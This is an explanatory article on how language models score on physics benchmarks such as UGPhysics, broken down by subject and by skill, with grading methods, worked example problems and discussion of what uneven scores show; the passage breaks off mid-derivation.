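# How accurately language models answer physics questions, by subject and by skill, and what uneven scores show

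## What a physics benchmark asks and how it is scored

A language model is a program that has learned, from very large amounts of text, to reply to text from a user. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions, with answers and a marking rule, that researchers use to compare models. *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (Ni, Chen and colleagues, 2025) catalogues 283 benchmarks, a small share of which cover physics. Physics benchmarks range from school exercises to research problems. Most papers lead with one total score per model, and some also break it down by branch of physics, such as optics or quantum mechanics, and by type of task, such as recalling a fact or deriving a formula. A model's result on one branch is a subject score, its result on one type of task is a skill score, and all of these scores together are its profile.

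The *UGPhysics* benchmark gives the fullest breakdown for undergraduate physics. Xu, Xu and colleagues presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025.

### One question and its answer

One electromagnetism question in UGPhysics is about an eddy-current brake. A metal disc of conductivity $\sigma$ and thickness $t$ spins at angular velocity $\omega$. A magnetic field $B$ passes straight through the disc in a small patch of area $a^2$ at a distance $r$ from the axis. The model must find the size of the current $I$ that the motion produces.

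The worked solution is short. Metal in the patch moves at speed $r\omega$, so the field sets up a voltage $r\omega Ba$ across it. The patch has length $a$ and cross-section $at$, which gives it a resistance of $a/(\sigma a t) = 1/(\sigma t)$. Dividing voltage by resistance gives

$$I = r\omega B a \sigma t.$$

This formula is the reference answer, the one that the benchmark treats as correct. (It leaves out the resistance of the rest of the disc, through which the current has to return. The question does not mention that simplification.)

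OpenAI's model o1-mini, from September 2024, answered $\pi\sigma\omega B t a^2$. The units are right, but the answer does not depend on $r$, so a patch near the rim would carry no more current than one near the axis. *UGPhysics* reprints the model's working, which adds up current from the centre of the disc outwards, as if the field covered the middle, and then replaces the result with a "standard" formula. Only the final answer counts towards the mark, so correct working with a slip in the last line scores zero, while a correct guess scores full marks.

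### From an answer to a mark

The grader is the program or model that decides whether an answer matches the reference answer. Grading is hard in physics because one correct answer can take many forms. For example, 0.055 s can be written as 55 ms, and an energy difference $E_2 - E_1$ can be written as $h\nu$ if the question defined it that way.

The grader that Xu and colleagues wrote works in two stages. A set of fixed rules goes first:

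- For a number, the rules put both answers into scientific notation, ignore the power of ten, and accept a difference of up to 1% in what remains.
- For a formula or an equation, they strip out physical constants such as the speed of light before comparing.
- For an interval, they compare the two endpoints.
- For true/false and multiple-choice questions, they convert both answers to the same format.

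Where a question has several answers, all of them must match. GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, then reviews every response that the rules rejected, using the question and the worked solution, and can reverse the verdict. *UGPhysics* reports that the grader agreed with human markers on 98 of 100 responses.

GPT-4o checks only the answers that the rules reject. It can therefore accept a correct answer written in an unfamiliar form, but it can't correct the rules when they accept a wrong answer, such as a number that is off by exactly a factor of ten.

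Accuracy is the share of questions on which the grader marks a model's final answer correct. That would be the whole story if a model always gave the same reply. Usually it does not, because the software picks each next word partly at random. Xu and colleagues asked each question once and, for nearly all models, switched the randomness off (OpenAI did not allow this for o1-mini). Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, instead had newer models attempt each question four times, and reported two figures:

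- mean@4 is the average accuracy over the four attempts.
- pass@4 is the share of questions that the model gets right in at least one of the four.

Suppose a model makes four attempts at each of five questions and gets 4, 4, 2, 1 and 0 of them right. It has succeeded in 11 attempts out of 20, so its mean@4 is 55%. It has solved four of the five questions at least once, so its pass@4 is 80%. In general, if $c_i$ is the number of correct attempts at question $i$ and there are $N$ questions,

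$$\text{mean@4} = \frac{1}{4N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i, \qquad \text{pass@4} = \frac{\text{number of questions with } c_i \ge 1}{N}.$$

Pass@4 is never lower than mean@4. The two are equal only when the model's four answers to each question are all right or all wrong, so the gap between them measures inconsistency. Mean@4 is more useful to someone who asks once and trusts the reply, and pass@4 to someone who can check four answers and discard the wrong ones.

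On a random sample of 100 UGPhysics questions, for instance, Ansari and colleagues measured a mean@4 of 83% and a pass@4 of 85% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. The model therefore solved 85 questions at least once and failed only 8 of its 340 attempts at them, so asking a question again would rarely have changed the result.

### How the questions came together

The problems in UGPhysics come from several undergraduate exercise books in Chinese. Xu and colleagues ran the scanned pages through text-recognition software, corrected the output by hand, and arranged each item as a problem, a solution and an answer. They removed near-duplicates and every problem that contained an image.

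Many textbook problems come in parts, with part (b) relying on the result of part (a). The team split these into separate questions and added the information needed to answer each one. An early mistake therefore doesn't carry into later parts the way it would in an exam. However, some questions still share a set-up, so a model that misunderstands it may lose several marks for one mistake.

UGPhysics also excludes proofs, estimates and explanations because they have no definite answer to check. The excluded problems include estimating the cosmic ray flux at sea level and discussing how water's polar molecules affect its dielectric constant at high and low frequencies. Physics students are commonly asked such questions, but a UGPhysics score doesn't measure how well a model answers them. Even the questions labeled "derivation" end in a result that a grader can compare with a reference answer.

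The team then translated everything into English, giving 5,520 problems, each in two languages, or 11,040 items. The problems fall into three domains, divided into 13 subjects and 59 topics. The counts here are for one language.

| Domain | Subjects, with number of questions | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanics and thermodynamics | Classical mechanics 836, statistical mechanics 560, thermodynamics 372, theoretical mechanics 319, relativity 207 | 2,294 |
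| Electromagnetism | Classical electromagnetism 390, wave optics 302, electrodynamics 184, geometrical optics 58 | 934 |
| Modern physics | Quantum mechanics 1,019, atomic physics 915, semiconductor physics 186, solid-state physics 172 | 2,292 |

Each question also has one of seven answer types: numerical value, expression, equation, interval, true/false, multiple choice, or a compound of several of these. The instructions given to the model name the subject and the answer type but include no worked examples. GPT-4o used each problem and its solution to sort the questions by skill into four categories: knowledge recall, laws application, math derivation and practical application. The 206 questions that fitted none of these went under "others".

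Exercise books circulate widely, so a model's training data may include a question or its solution, which researchers call contamination. To check for it, Xu and colleagues cut off the text of a problem and its solution at random points and tested whether a model continued with exactly the next five tokens (words or pieces of words). For each of the eight models whose results *UGPhysics* lists, fewer than 1% of items showed such a match. This is good evidence against word-for-word memorization, but weaker evidence against training on the same exercise in different wording, which is quite possible for standard textbook problems.

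### The 2025 results, and the kinds of model behind them

Xu and colleagues tested 31 models. The best, o1-mini, scored 49.8%, averaged over the English and Chinese versions. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B came second with 40.2% and was the best downloadable model. No other model passed 40%, and 15 of the 31 stayed below 20%. These scores are now out of date. Ansari and colleagues tested three leading models of 2026 on a sample of 100 of the same questions in English and measured a mean@4 of 78% to 87%, even before an expert audit removed faulty questions.

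A frontier model is one of the most capable models available at a given date. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI by capability, with no fixed threshold for model size or training compute, and says the boundary moves with the technology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also sets no precise boundary, using the phrase "particularly capable general-purpose AI". A model can therefore lose the label as better ones appear. GPT-4o, which scored 38.7% on UGPhysics, was a frontier model in 2024 and was good enough then to grade other models' answers.

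An open model is one whose weights, the numbers it learns in training, are free to download. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that users can then modify the model without restriction. This helps benchmarking because other researchers can rerun the same test on the same file years later, whereas a company can change or withdraw a model that it keeps on its own servers. An open model can also be a frontier model, which is how Ansari and colleagues describe the open model Kimi K3.

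A reasoning model is trained to write out a long chain of working before it answers. This uses more computing power on each question, an approach that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists as inference-time scaling. Both o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B are reasoning models. DeepSeek made the second by training one of Meta's Llama models on the output of its own larger reasoning model. LLaMA3.3-70B-Instruct, a model of the same family and size without that training, scored 31.0%, about nine points lower than the DeepSeek model.

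Some of that gap may come from the test conditions. Xu and colleagues let reasoning models write up to 8,192 tokens per question and most others 4,096. The larger limit may still have been too low, since o1-mini could return nothing if it ran over. Its 49.8% might understate what it could do with a higher limit, though *UGPhysics* doesn't report how often it returned nothing for this reason.

### Why anyone splits a total

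A benchmark's total score is the average of its subject scores, weighted by each subject's share of the questions. On UGPhysics, quantum mechanics, atomic physics and classical mechanics make up just over half of the questions, while geometrical optics makes up about 1%. Failing every question on lenses and mirrors would lower a model's total by at most about one percentage point, so the total is little use to someone who wants to use the model to design lenses.

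An average over languages can also hide large differences. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B scored 46.0% in English and 34.4% in Chinese, while o1-mini's two scores were less than half a point apart. The physics is identical in both versions, so the drop most likely comes from how much Chinese text the underlying Llama model was trained on.

Two models with nearly the same total score may also fail on different things. *Unearthing Skill-Level Insights for Understanding Trade-Offs of Foundation Models* (2024) shows this outside physics. The researchers sorted about 46,000 questions from 12 benchmarks by the skills each one needs, then compared three leading models of the time whose overall accuracies were within 0.4% of each other. Gemini 1.5 Pro was on average 18% more accurate than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at computing molar mass, and 19% less accurate at applying constitutional law. With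 hundreds of skills, some large gaps would appear by chance, but those would not carry over to new questions. The researchers therefore sent each new question to whichever model had the best record on the skills involved, and overall accuracy rose by 3%.

UGPhysics also has a pair of this kind, though the contrast is much smaller. In English, GPT-4o scored 39.3% and Qwen2.5-Math-72B, an open model specialised for mathematics, scored 39.6%. The mathematics model was about two points better on derivations and about two points worse on recall, as one would expect from its training. GPT-4o led by about four points in both solid-state physics and electrodynamics. Among the subjects in electromagnetism and modern physics, the widest gap was in geometrical optics, where Qwen2.5-Math-72B answered 17 of 58 questions correctly (29.3%) and GPT-4o answered 12 (20.7%).

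## Accuracy by physics subject

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B correctly answered 107 of the 186 semiconductor questions in the English version of UGPhysics, a subject score of 57.5%. How well this score measures the model's knowledge of semiconductors depends on which topics UGPhysics labels as semiconductors, and on whether a different set of semiconductor questions would give a similar result.

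### What a subject label covers

Some subject labels in UGPhysics are broader than they sound. Of the 915 questions under atomic physics, only 311 are about atoms and molecules. Another 207 are about experimental methods and particle beams, 200 about nuclear physics and 197 about particle physics. A model that is excellent on atomic spectra but poor on nuclear reactions could therefore get a middling score for atomic physics.

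Other labels are narrower than they sound. The relativity label has 207 questions, of which 184 are on special relativity, 18 on general relativity and five on cosmology. A high relativity score is therefore little evidence that a model can answer questions about curved spacetime. Another 58 questions, on relativistic electrodynamics, count towards the electrodynamics score.

Tests also divide physics into subjects differently, so two mechanics scores may cover rather different physics. In UGPhysics, 179 of the 836 classical mechanics questions are about vibrations and waves, which many textbooks treat separately. Special relativity is a separate subject in UGPhysics, but it is part of classical mechanics in a set of exam-style questions from University College London, discussed below.

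### Subject scores on UGPhysics

The table shows the percentage of English-language questions in each subject that five of the stronger models tested in *UGPhysics* answered correctly. All five are open models. Mistral Large is a general-purpose model from the French company Mistral AI, and QwQ-32B-Preview is an early reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team.

| Subject (questions) | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Mistral Large | Qwen2.5-Math-72B | QwQ-32B-Preview | LLaMA3.3-70B |
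|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semiconductor physics (186) | 57.5 | 48.9 | 47.8 | 43.5 | 44.1 |
| Atomic physics (915) | 53.7 | 47.1 | 43.6 | 45.4 | 43.8 |
| Relativity (207) | 50.2 | 38.6 | 44.0 | 44.0 | 32.4 |
| Quantum mechanics (1,019) | 46.7 | 42.4 | 39.4 | 33.6 | 34.5 |
| Wave optics (302) | 46.7 | 37.7 | 36.1 | 41.4 | 36.4 |
| Classical electromagnetism (390) | 46.4 | 43.3 | 40.3 | 35.4 | 33.8 |
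| Thermodynamics (372) | 45.7 | 42.7 | 37.1 | 40.1 | 41.7 |
| Classical mechanics (836) | 44.3 | 36.7 | 42.2 | 37.4 | 32.7 |
| Solid-state physics (172) | 40.7 | 34.3 | 32.0 | 27.3 | 36.6 |
| Statistical mechanics (560) | 40.4 | 38.0 | 37.3 | 33.0 | 33.2 |
| Theoretical mechanics (319) | 38.2 | 35.7 | 36.4 | 33.5 | 28.2 |
| Electrodynamics (184) | 34.8 | 33.2 | 28.3 | 31.5 | 31.0 |
| Geometrical optics (58) | 25.9 | 24.1 | 29.3 | 20.7 | 20.7 |

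Semiconductor physics and atomic physics are among the three highest-scoring subjects for all five models, and geometrical optics is the lowest or second lowest. OpenAI's o1-mini, the best-performing model in the paper, scores 64.0% in semiconductor physics, 58.6% in atomic physics and 27.6% in geometrical optics.

This agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks, because every model answered the same questions. If the 186 semiconductor questions happen to be easy, or require more recall of facts than derivation, every model will score higher.

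Xu and colleagues describe the differences between subjects as "relatively small". They cite average accuracy over eight strong models: 27.0% in semiconductor physics, 22.9% in atomic physics and 13.8% in theoretical mechanics, with six of the 13 subjects close to 19%. They note that accuracy in mathematics can range from 10% to 70% across topics.

Those averages do not match the paper's own tables. The eight models with the highest totals each scored above 42% on the English semiconductor questions, so their average cannot be 27.0%. Even the average over all 31 models is about 34% in English and 30% in Chinese. The tables are more trustworthy than the stated averages, because weighting DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B's subject scores by the number of questions reproduces its published total of 40.2%.

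The differences between subjects in the tables are sizable. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B scores 32 points higher on its best subject than on its worst. The gap is still 23 points without geometrical optics, where a single question is worth 1.7 points. By comparison, the model's English total is only ten points above that of LLaMA3.3-70B, the lowest-scoring model in the table.

The description fits the five subjects in the middle of the table. The same model's scores in quantum mechanics, wave optics, classical electromagnetism, thermodynamics and classical mechanics are all within 2.5 points of each other, and these subjects contain just over half of the questions.

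The order of the subjects also changes with the language. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B scores 46.7% on wave optics in English and 25.2% in Chinese, so the subject drops from fifth place to last. Its geometrical optics score is slightly higher in Chinese, at 29.3%.

QwQ-32B-Preview drops from 41.4% in English to 25.5% in Chinese in wave optics, even though its total scores in the two languages are almost identical. Weak Chinese therefore doesn't explain its drop, though it might explain one in a model built on Llama. Qwen2.5-Math-72B gains two points in Chinese. The optics is the same in both versions, so the cause is more likely to be the wording, the translation or the marking.

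All of these subject scores are for models from 2024 and early 2025. Wizwand's *Physics Problem Solving on UGPhysics*, a web page that collects results, lists an August 2025 score for a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5, but that score of 67.6% is an overall figure and doesn't show which subjects improved. Ansari and colleagues tested the frontier models of 2026 on a sample of 100 questions, which averages fewer than eight per subject, too few to show improvement by subject.

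### University course questions over several generations of models

*Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (Donaldson, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) tracks models' improvement in classical mechanics, quantum mechanics and electromagnetism. It uses 30 questions from earlier research at University College London, ten in each subject. Two of each ten require an explanation and the rest a calculation.

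Every model answered each question three times, each time in a new conversation. The prompt included the number of marks available and instructions to act as a top physics student and work step by step. People marked the solutions using a scheme that gave credit for partly correct work, but a correct final answer reached through faulty working scored zero. The results are therefore percentages of the available marks, which are usually higher than all-or-nothing accuracy would be.

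Donaldson and colleagues sorted the first six models into three generations, the last of which dates from January 2025.

| Model | Generation | Classical mechanics | Quantum mechanics | Electromagnetism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1 | 85.2 | 85.1 | 55.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1 | 85.2 | 87.5 | 74.6 |
| o1 | 2 | 90.4 | 95.2 | 77.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2 | 94.8 | 98.2 | 75.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 | 97.9 | 98.5 | 89.0 |
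| o3-mini-high | 3 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 90.5 |

Second-generation models came close to saturation in quantum mechanics, and third-generation models did in classical mechanics. Saturation is the point at which models score so near the maximum that a test no longer tells them apart. Donaldson and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of work each subject requires. Quantum mechanics problems at this level are largely algebra with strict formal rules, which suits a model trained on text, whereas a classical mechanics problem often requires the solver to set up the forces correctly first. For example, the earlier models had trouble with a question about a go-kart on a banked track with friction, where several forces have to balance.

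The explanation is plausible, but the study does not test it. The difference it is meant to explain is also small. In the second generation, quantum mechanics led by 3 to 5 points. Each subject had only ten questions, and each score had a standard error of roughly 2 to 3.5 points.

#### The inverse Lorentz transformation

A more specific mistake in classical mechanics came on a problem about a particle of mass $m$ that decays into two photons, which leave in opposite directions along the $x$-axis. In the particle's rest frame, each photon has energy $E^* = mc^2/2$. The task is to find the photons' energies and momenta in the laboratory, where the particle moves along the $x$-axis at speed $v = \beta c$.

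Going from the rest frame to the laboratory requires the inverse Lorentz transformation,

$$E_{\text{lab}} = \gamma\,(E^* + v p_x^*), \qquad \gamma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\beta^2}},$$

where $p_x^*$ is the photon's momentum in the rest frame, equal to $+E^*/c$ for the forward photon and $-E^*/c$ for the backward one. This gives

$$E_{\text{lab}} = \gamma\,(1 \pm \beta)\,\frac{mc^2}{2}.$$

With the question's values of $m = 10\ \text{GeV}/c^2$ and $\beta = 0.8$, the forward photon has an energy of 15 GeV and the backward photon about 1.7 GeV.

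The early models consistently used the standard transformation, which has a minus sign instead of a plus and converts laboratory values into rest-frame values. This swaps the two photons' energies, giving the forward photon 1.7 GeV and the backward one 15 GeV. Donaldson and colleagues think the models probably used the standard form when the problem called for the inverse because the standard form is far more common in physics texts.

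#### Where the electromagnetism marks went

All six models scored lowest in electromagnetism, by a wide margin. A few questions accounted for much of that margin, and the models lost some marks for reasons other than incorrect physics.

The worst result was on a circuit problem worth 11 of the 88 electromagnetism marks. The problem cannot be solved without its diagram, but the models worked from a text version. They invented junctions or put resistors on the wrong branches. The first two generations scored between 12% and 15% on it, which lowered their electromagnetism scores by about 11 percentage points. On another question, models lost marks for not stating that light is an electromagnetic wave, which Donaldson and colleagues attribute to a peculiarity of the mark scheme.

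A third question did expose a physics error. A long straight wire carries a current $I$ downwards, and a square loop of side $L$ lies at a distance $d$ to its right. The magnetic flux through the loop is

$$\Phi = \frac{\mu_0 I L}{2\pi}\,\ln\frac{d+L}{d}.$$

If the loop moves away from the wire at speed $v$, the flux falls, and the induced voltage has the size

$$|\mathcal{E}| = \frac{\mu_0 I L^2 v}{2\pi d\,(d+L)}.$$

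The models calculated the flux correctly. The last mark was for the direction of the induced current. The field at the loop points out of the page and weakens as the loop moves away, so the current flows counterclockwise to oppose the decrease in flux. Almost every model in the first three generations missed this mark and scored 10 out of 11.

#### The same subjects with other questions

For newer models, Donaldson and colleagues cut the set to 18 questions, six per subject. By late 2025, scores in all three subjects were near the maximum, so a few marks decided which subject ranked highest. GPT-5.1 scored 98.7% in classical mechanics, 100% in quantum mechanics and 98.0% in electromagnetism. DeepSeek-V3.2 did better in classical mechanics (100%) than in quantum mechanics (97.7%).

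Donaldson and colleagues also recalculated the older models' scores on the shorter set. DeepSeek-V3's electromagnetism score rose from 89.0% to 96.6% because four questions, including the one about the circuit, no longer counted. The gap between its quantum mechanics and electromagnetism scores shrank from 9.5 points to 1.7.

They also wrote 15 new questions that depend on a diagram, and this time gave the models the images. GPT-4o now scored highest in electromagnetism, with 87.4%, compared with 81.5% in quantum mechanics and 80.8% in classical mechanics. Gemini 2.5 Flash also scored highest in electromagnetism, with 94.6%, 12 points above its score in classical mechanics.

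Part of the reversal comes from having the pictures, and part may come from how the subjects are labeled. The quantum mechanics questions in this set were about Feynman diagrams, which represent interactions between particles, and UGPhysics classes particle physics under atomic physics.

### Tests that put the subjects in a different order

A larger comparison is possible because DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B was evaluated on two broad tests. One comes from *Scaling Physical Reasoning with the PHYSICS Dataset* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025), which draws problems from more than 100 textbooks, from high-school to graduate level. Its test set has 2,000 items, half in English and half in Chinese, divided equally among five fields.

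The next table groups the 13 UGPhysics subjects into the same five fields so that the results can be compared. Statistical mechanics goes with thermodynamics, and relativity with modern physics. Both columns give this model's accuracy in percent over both languages.

| Field | UGPhysics | PHYSICS |
|---|---|---|
| Modern physics | 43.4 | 40.8 |
| Thermodynamics | 38.8 | 36.0 |
| Mechanics | 37.7 | 51.3 |
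| Electromagnetism | 36.7 | 48.3 |
| Optics | 34.6 | 51.3 |

The order of the model's scores by field nearly reverses between UGPhysics and PHYSICS. Modern physics and thermodynamics are its two best fields on UGPhysics and its two worst on PHYSICS, while optics moves from last to joint first. The grouping into fields is approximate, but moving relativity into mechanics would not change the order.

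The stronger models on PHYSICS had similar patterns of scores across subjects. OpenAI's o3 scored highest in electromagnetism (66.8%) and lowest in modern physics (48.8%). GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 also did best in electromagnetism. On the London questions, however, all six of the earlier models did worst in that subject.

Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations for the low scores in thermodynamics. The subject may be more advanced and specialized, and the models' training data may contain fewer examples of it than of mechanics or electromagnetism.

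The second explanation, a shortage of thermodynamics in the training data, cannot account for the reversal. Such a shortage should lower DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B's thermodynamics score on both tests, because its training was the same for both. But the model scored slightly higher in thermodynamics than in mechanics on UGPhysics, and 15 points lower on PHYSICS.

So the difference must come mainly from the tests. One possible cause is the level of the questions. On PHYSICS, this model scored 75.0% on high-school questions and 39.2% on questions for physics majors. A model will therefore score higher in a field with a larger share of easy questions, even if it is no better at that field.

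In a smaller study, Bralin and Rebello (2025) gave OpenAI's o3-mini 408 problems from 20 chapters of a standard undergraduate textbook and collected five solutions to each. The model solved 94% of the problems, doing best on early mechanics topics and having more trouble with later ones such as waves and thermodynamics. The thermodynamics result agrees with PHYSICS. The difficulty with waves would be hard to see on UGPhysics, which includes wave questions in its classical mechanics score.

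Models scored very differently on quantum mechanics in PhysUniBench, a 2025 benchmark with multiple-choice and open-ended questions. According to an article by FirstPrinciples, GPT-4o was the only model to solve any of the open-ended quantum mechanics questions, and it got 6.2% right. All models scored in the low single digits on open-ended questions in thermodynamics and relativity.

GPT-4o's results on questions labeled quantum mechanics vary widely between tests. It earned 85.1% of the marks on the London questions, but its accuracy was 41.7% on the English version of UGPhysics and 6.2% on the open-ended part of PhysUniBench. Partial credit raises the London score but does not explain the 35-point gap between the other two.

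### What a "strong" or "weak" subject means

In the results above, the best and worst subjects change with the choice of questions, the language, and whether the model can see the diagrams. A low thermodynamics score on one test therefore doesn't show that a model is weak at thermodynamics in general. Showing that would take more than one score, ideally low scores in the subject on several tests at a similar level by different authors. None of the subjects here meets that standard.

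Comparing two models on the same subject is safer than comparing two subjects for the same model, because both models answer the same questions. On the English UGPhysics questions, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B beat LLaMA3.3-70B, its counterpart without reasoning training, by 18 points in relativity and 13 in semiconductor physics, but by only about four in thermodynamics, solid-state physics and electrodynamics. Ranked by accuracy, relativity was tenth of the 13 subjects for the Llama model and third for the DeepSeek model. Reasoning training seems to have helped much more in some subjects than in others, although the DeepSeek model's higher token limit may also have helped, especially with long calculations.

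Specific errors can also be better evidence than a low subject score. Finding the direction of an induced current is a much narrower task than "electromagnetism", and Donaldson and colleagues saw generation after generation of models fail at it. The models of late 2025 got it right only some of the time. Users can check the direction by hand, which is more practical than distrusting everything a model writes about electromagnetism.

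## Accuracy by type of skill: recall, law application, derivation and practical use

*UGPhysics* groups its questions by subject and by which of four skills they require. The table gives the paper's definition of each skill, slightly shortened, with an example.

| Skill | Definition | Example question |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge recall | Remembering and understanding basic concepts, formulas and definitions, such as units and the properties of physical quantities, "without requiring deep reasoning or complex calculations" | What is the SI unit of magnetic flux? |
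| Laws application | Understanding and applying important physical laws, which includes knowing their content, conditions and scope and deciding whether they fit a given situation | Two known charges are 10 cm apart. What force acts on each? |
| Math derivation | Using known laws or principles and rigorous mathematics to derive or prove new relationships | Derive the conservation of momentum from Newton's second law. |
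| Practical application | Using knowledge, laws and derivations to solve real-world problems: analyzing the situation, building a physical model and calculating | Find a car's final speed using the work-energy theorem. |

The examples for derivation and practical application come from the paper. For recall, the paper lists only kinds of fact, and for law application it lists only laws, including Coulomb's law for the force between charges, so the example questions in those two rows were written as illustrations.

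### How GPT-4o assigned the labels

GPT-4o labelled every question. It received the problem, the worked solution, the answer and the four definitions, with instructions to pick the one category that best matched the thinking required. It also had to consider how complex the problem was and how much creativity and depth of knowledge it required.

GPT-4o had to give each question a single label, even when the question needed several skills. In the study of skills across 12 benchmarks described earlier, one question could count towards several skills.

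*UGPhysics* reports no human check of the skill labels. The comparison with human markers described earlier tested only the grader.

Wrong labels could make the gaps between skill scores look smaller or larger than they are. If GPT-4o mislabeled questions at random, each category would contain some questions from the others, and the gaps would look smaller. If it tended to label easy questions as recall and hard ones as derivation, the gaps would look larger.

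GPT-4o was also one of the models tested, so it might have classified the questions it found easy as recall. Its scores show no sign of this. In English, it scored 32 points higher on recall than on derivation, compared with 31 points for both Mistral Large and LLaMA3.3-70B.

### The skill scores

The next table gives English-language accuracy in percent for OpenAI's two strongest models in the paper and for two open models.

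| Skill (questions) | o1-mini | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge recall (584) | 69.2 | 63.4 | 64.4 | 64.7 |
| Laws application (1,957) | 53.6 | 42.5 | 49.4 | 42.5 |
| Practical application (553) | 47.9 | 34.5 | 43.0 | 37.4 |
| Math derivation (2,220) | 42.2 | 31.4 | 38.6 | 33.6 |

Derivation and law application make up three quarters of the questions and recall only about a tenth, so a model that improved its recall score by ten points would gain only about one point overall.

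All 31 models did best at recall and second best at law application, in both English and Chinese. As with subject scores, the order is this consistent partly because every model answered the same questions.

The models' weakest skill depends on the language. In English, 28 of the 31 models scored lowest on derivation, but in Chinese, 23 scored lowest on practical application. Mistral Large's practical score, for example, fell from 37.4% in English to 27.1% in Chinese, while its derivation score rose from 33.6% to 34.9%.

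Weak Chinese doesn't fully explain the drop in practical scores, because Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, which trained on a great deal of Chinese text, shows the same pattern. It scored 33.3% on practical questions in English and 26.8% in Chinese, while its derivation score was three points higher in Chinese. Wave optics may explain part of the drop, since it makes up 80 of the 553 practical questions and several models did much worse on it in Chinese. But Mistral Large answered 57 fewer practical questions correctly in Chinese and only 25 fewer wave optics questions, so most of the drop probably has another cause, such as the wording, the translation or the marking.

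Xu and colleagues conclude that recall is relatively easy for models and derivation is hard, because a derivation in physics requires physical knowledge and an understanding of what the symbols mean, as well as mathematical skill. They note that o1-mini scores over 90% on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and over 60% on olympiad and undergraduate mathematics. Its derivation score on UGPhysics was 42.2% in English and 45.1% in Chinese.

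That comparison fits their explanation, but the tests differ in difficulty, answer format and marking, and any of these differences could produce a gap of 15 or 20 points. The claim that derivation is the weakest skill should also be limited to English.

Ansari and colleagues' 2026 sample of 100 questions is too small to update these skill scores, because it would contain only about ten recall questions and ten practical ones.

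### What mathematics training changed

If derivation questions mainly test mathematics, extra training in mathematics should help with them more than with the other types of question. We can check this by comparing Qwen2.5-72B with Qwen2.5-Math-72B, a model of the same size that Alibaba trained further on mathematical material.

In English, the mathematics model scored higher by 4.6 points on recall, 3.4 on law application, 4.7 on derivation and 0.5 on practical application. The practical gain amounts to three questions out of 553. Derivations made up 104 of the 200 extra questions it answered correctly.

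In these figures, the mathematics model does better than the general-purpose model on everything except practical problems, but the pattern is different in Chinese and between the smaller 7B versions of the two models. The table shows how many points the mathematics model gained or lost relative to the general-purpose model.

| Skill | 72B, English | 72B, Chinese | 7B, English | 7B, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
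| Knowledge recall | +4.6 | +0.2 | −3.1 | −5.1 |
| Laws application | +3.4 | +1.2 | −0.5 | −1.4 |
| Math derivation | +4.7 | +5.8 | +1.4 | +3.1 |
| Practical application | +0.5 | +1.8 | +0.9 | −2.5 |

Derivation is the only skill that improved in all four comparisons. The 1.4-point gain could easily be chance, but the other three are less likely to be, because the category has 2,220 questions. Mathematics training therefore seems especially useful for the questions labeled as derivation.

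The recall results are much less consistent, ranging from a gain of 4.6 points to a loss of 5.1. Further training on mathematics alone may cause a small model to lose some physics facts, though *UGPhysics* does not test this.

The mathematics model led its general-purpose counterpart by 3.3 points at the larger size and 0.14 at the smaller, across all questions and both languages. Specialized models usually lead by around ten points or more on mathematics tests. Xu and colleagues take this difference as a reason to train models on more physics.

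Nvidia trained OpenMath2-Llama-3.1-70B, a Llama model, on expanded versions of two problem sets, MATH (competition mathematics) and GSM8K (school arithmetic). It scored 16.7% on English derivations, seven points below Meta's own LLaMA3.1-70B-Instruct, and also scored lower on the other three skills. Practice on school and competition problems evidently either did not carry over to undergraduate physics or weakened other abilities.

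### Questions that fit several labels

The paper's own example of practical application shows how much the categories overlap. Suppose a car of mass 1,200 kg is moving at 10 m/s when a net force of 3,000 N pushes it forward over 50 m. The work-energy theorem states that the work done equals the change in kinetic energy:

$$Fd = \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}mv_0^2,$$

so the final speed is

$$v = \sqrt{v_0^2 + \frac{2Fd}{m}} = \sqrt{100 + 250} \approx 18.7\ \text{m/s}.$$

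The solver applies one law and calculates. If the question were about "a body of mass $m$" instead of a car, the solution would be the same, but law application would be the more natural label. If the question asked for $v$ in terms of the other symbols, it could be labelled a derivation.

The question about the eddy-current brake is just as hard to classify. Three of the four labels would be defensible, because a brake is a real device, the solution applies the law of induction and Ohm's law, and the result is a derived formula. *UGPhysics* does not report which label GPT-4o gave it.

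Derivations depend on recall too. One kind of example that the paper gives is deriving thermodynamic relations from the ideal gas law, $pV = nRT$. To find the work done by a gas that expands from volume $V_1$ to $V_2$ at constant temperature, the solver needs that law and the definition of work, followed by one integral:

$$W = \int_{V_1}^{V_2} p\,dV = nRT\int_{V_1}^{V_2}\frac{dV}{V} = nRT\ln\frac{V_2}{V_1}.$$

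A model will fail a derivation that needs the gas law if it can't recall the law, however good its calculus. But it can get the mark without deriving anything if it recalls the final formula, which is in most thermodynamics textbooks.

This is possible because the derivations in UGPhysics all end in a checkable result and none are proofs. The paper's other example of a derivation, the conservation of momentum, would be hard to ask about in this format because the problem would have to state the result the model is supposed to derive.

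#### A derivation marked by its last line

One failure reprinted in *UGPhysics* shows what marking by the final expression can miss. A crystal has $N$ atoms and $N$ normal positions for them, plus $N'$ gaps between those positions that can each hold an atom. Moving an atom into a gap takes energy $w$. The model must derive the most probable number $n$ of displaced atoms at temperature $T$, assuming that $n$ is much larger than 1.

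The number of possible arrangements is $\binom{N}{n}\binom{N'}{n}$, since there are $n$ empty normal positions and $n$ filled gaps. Balancing this against the energy cost gives

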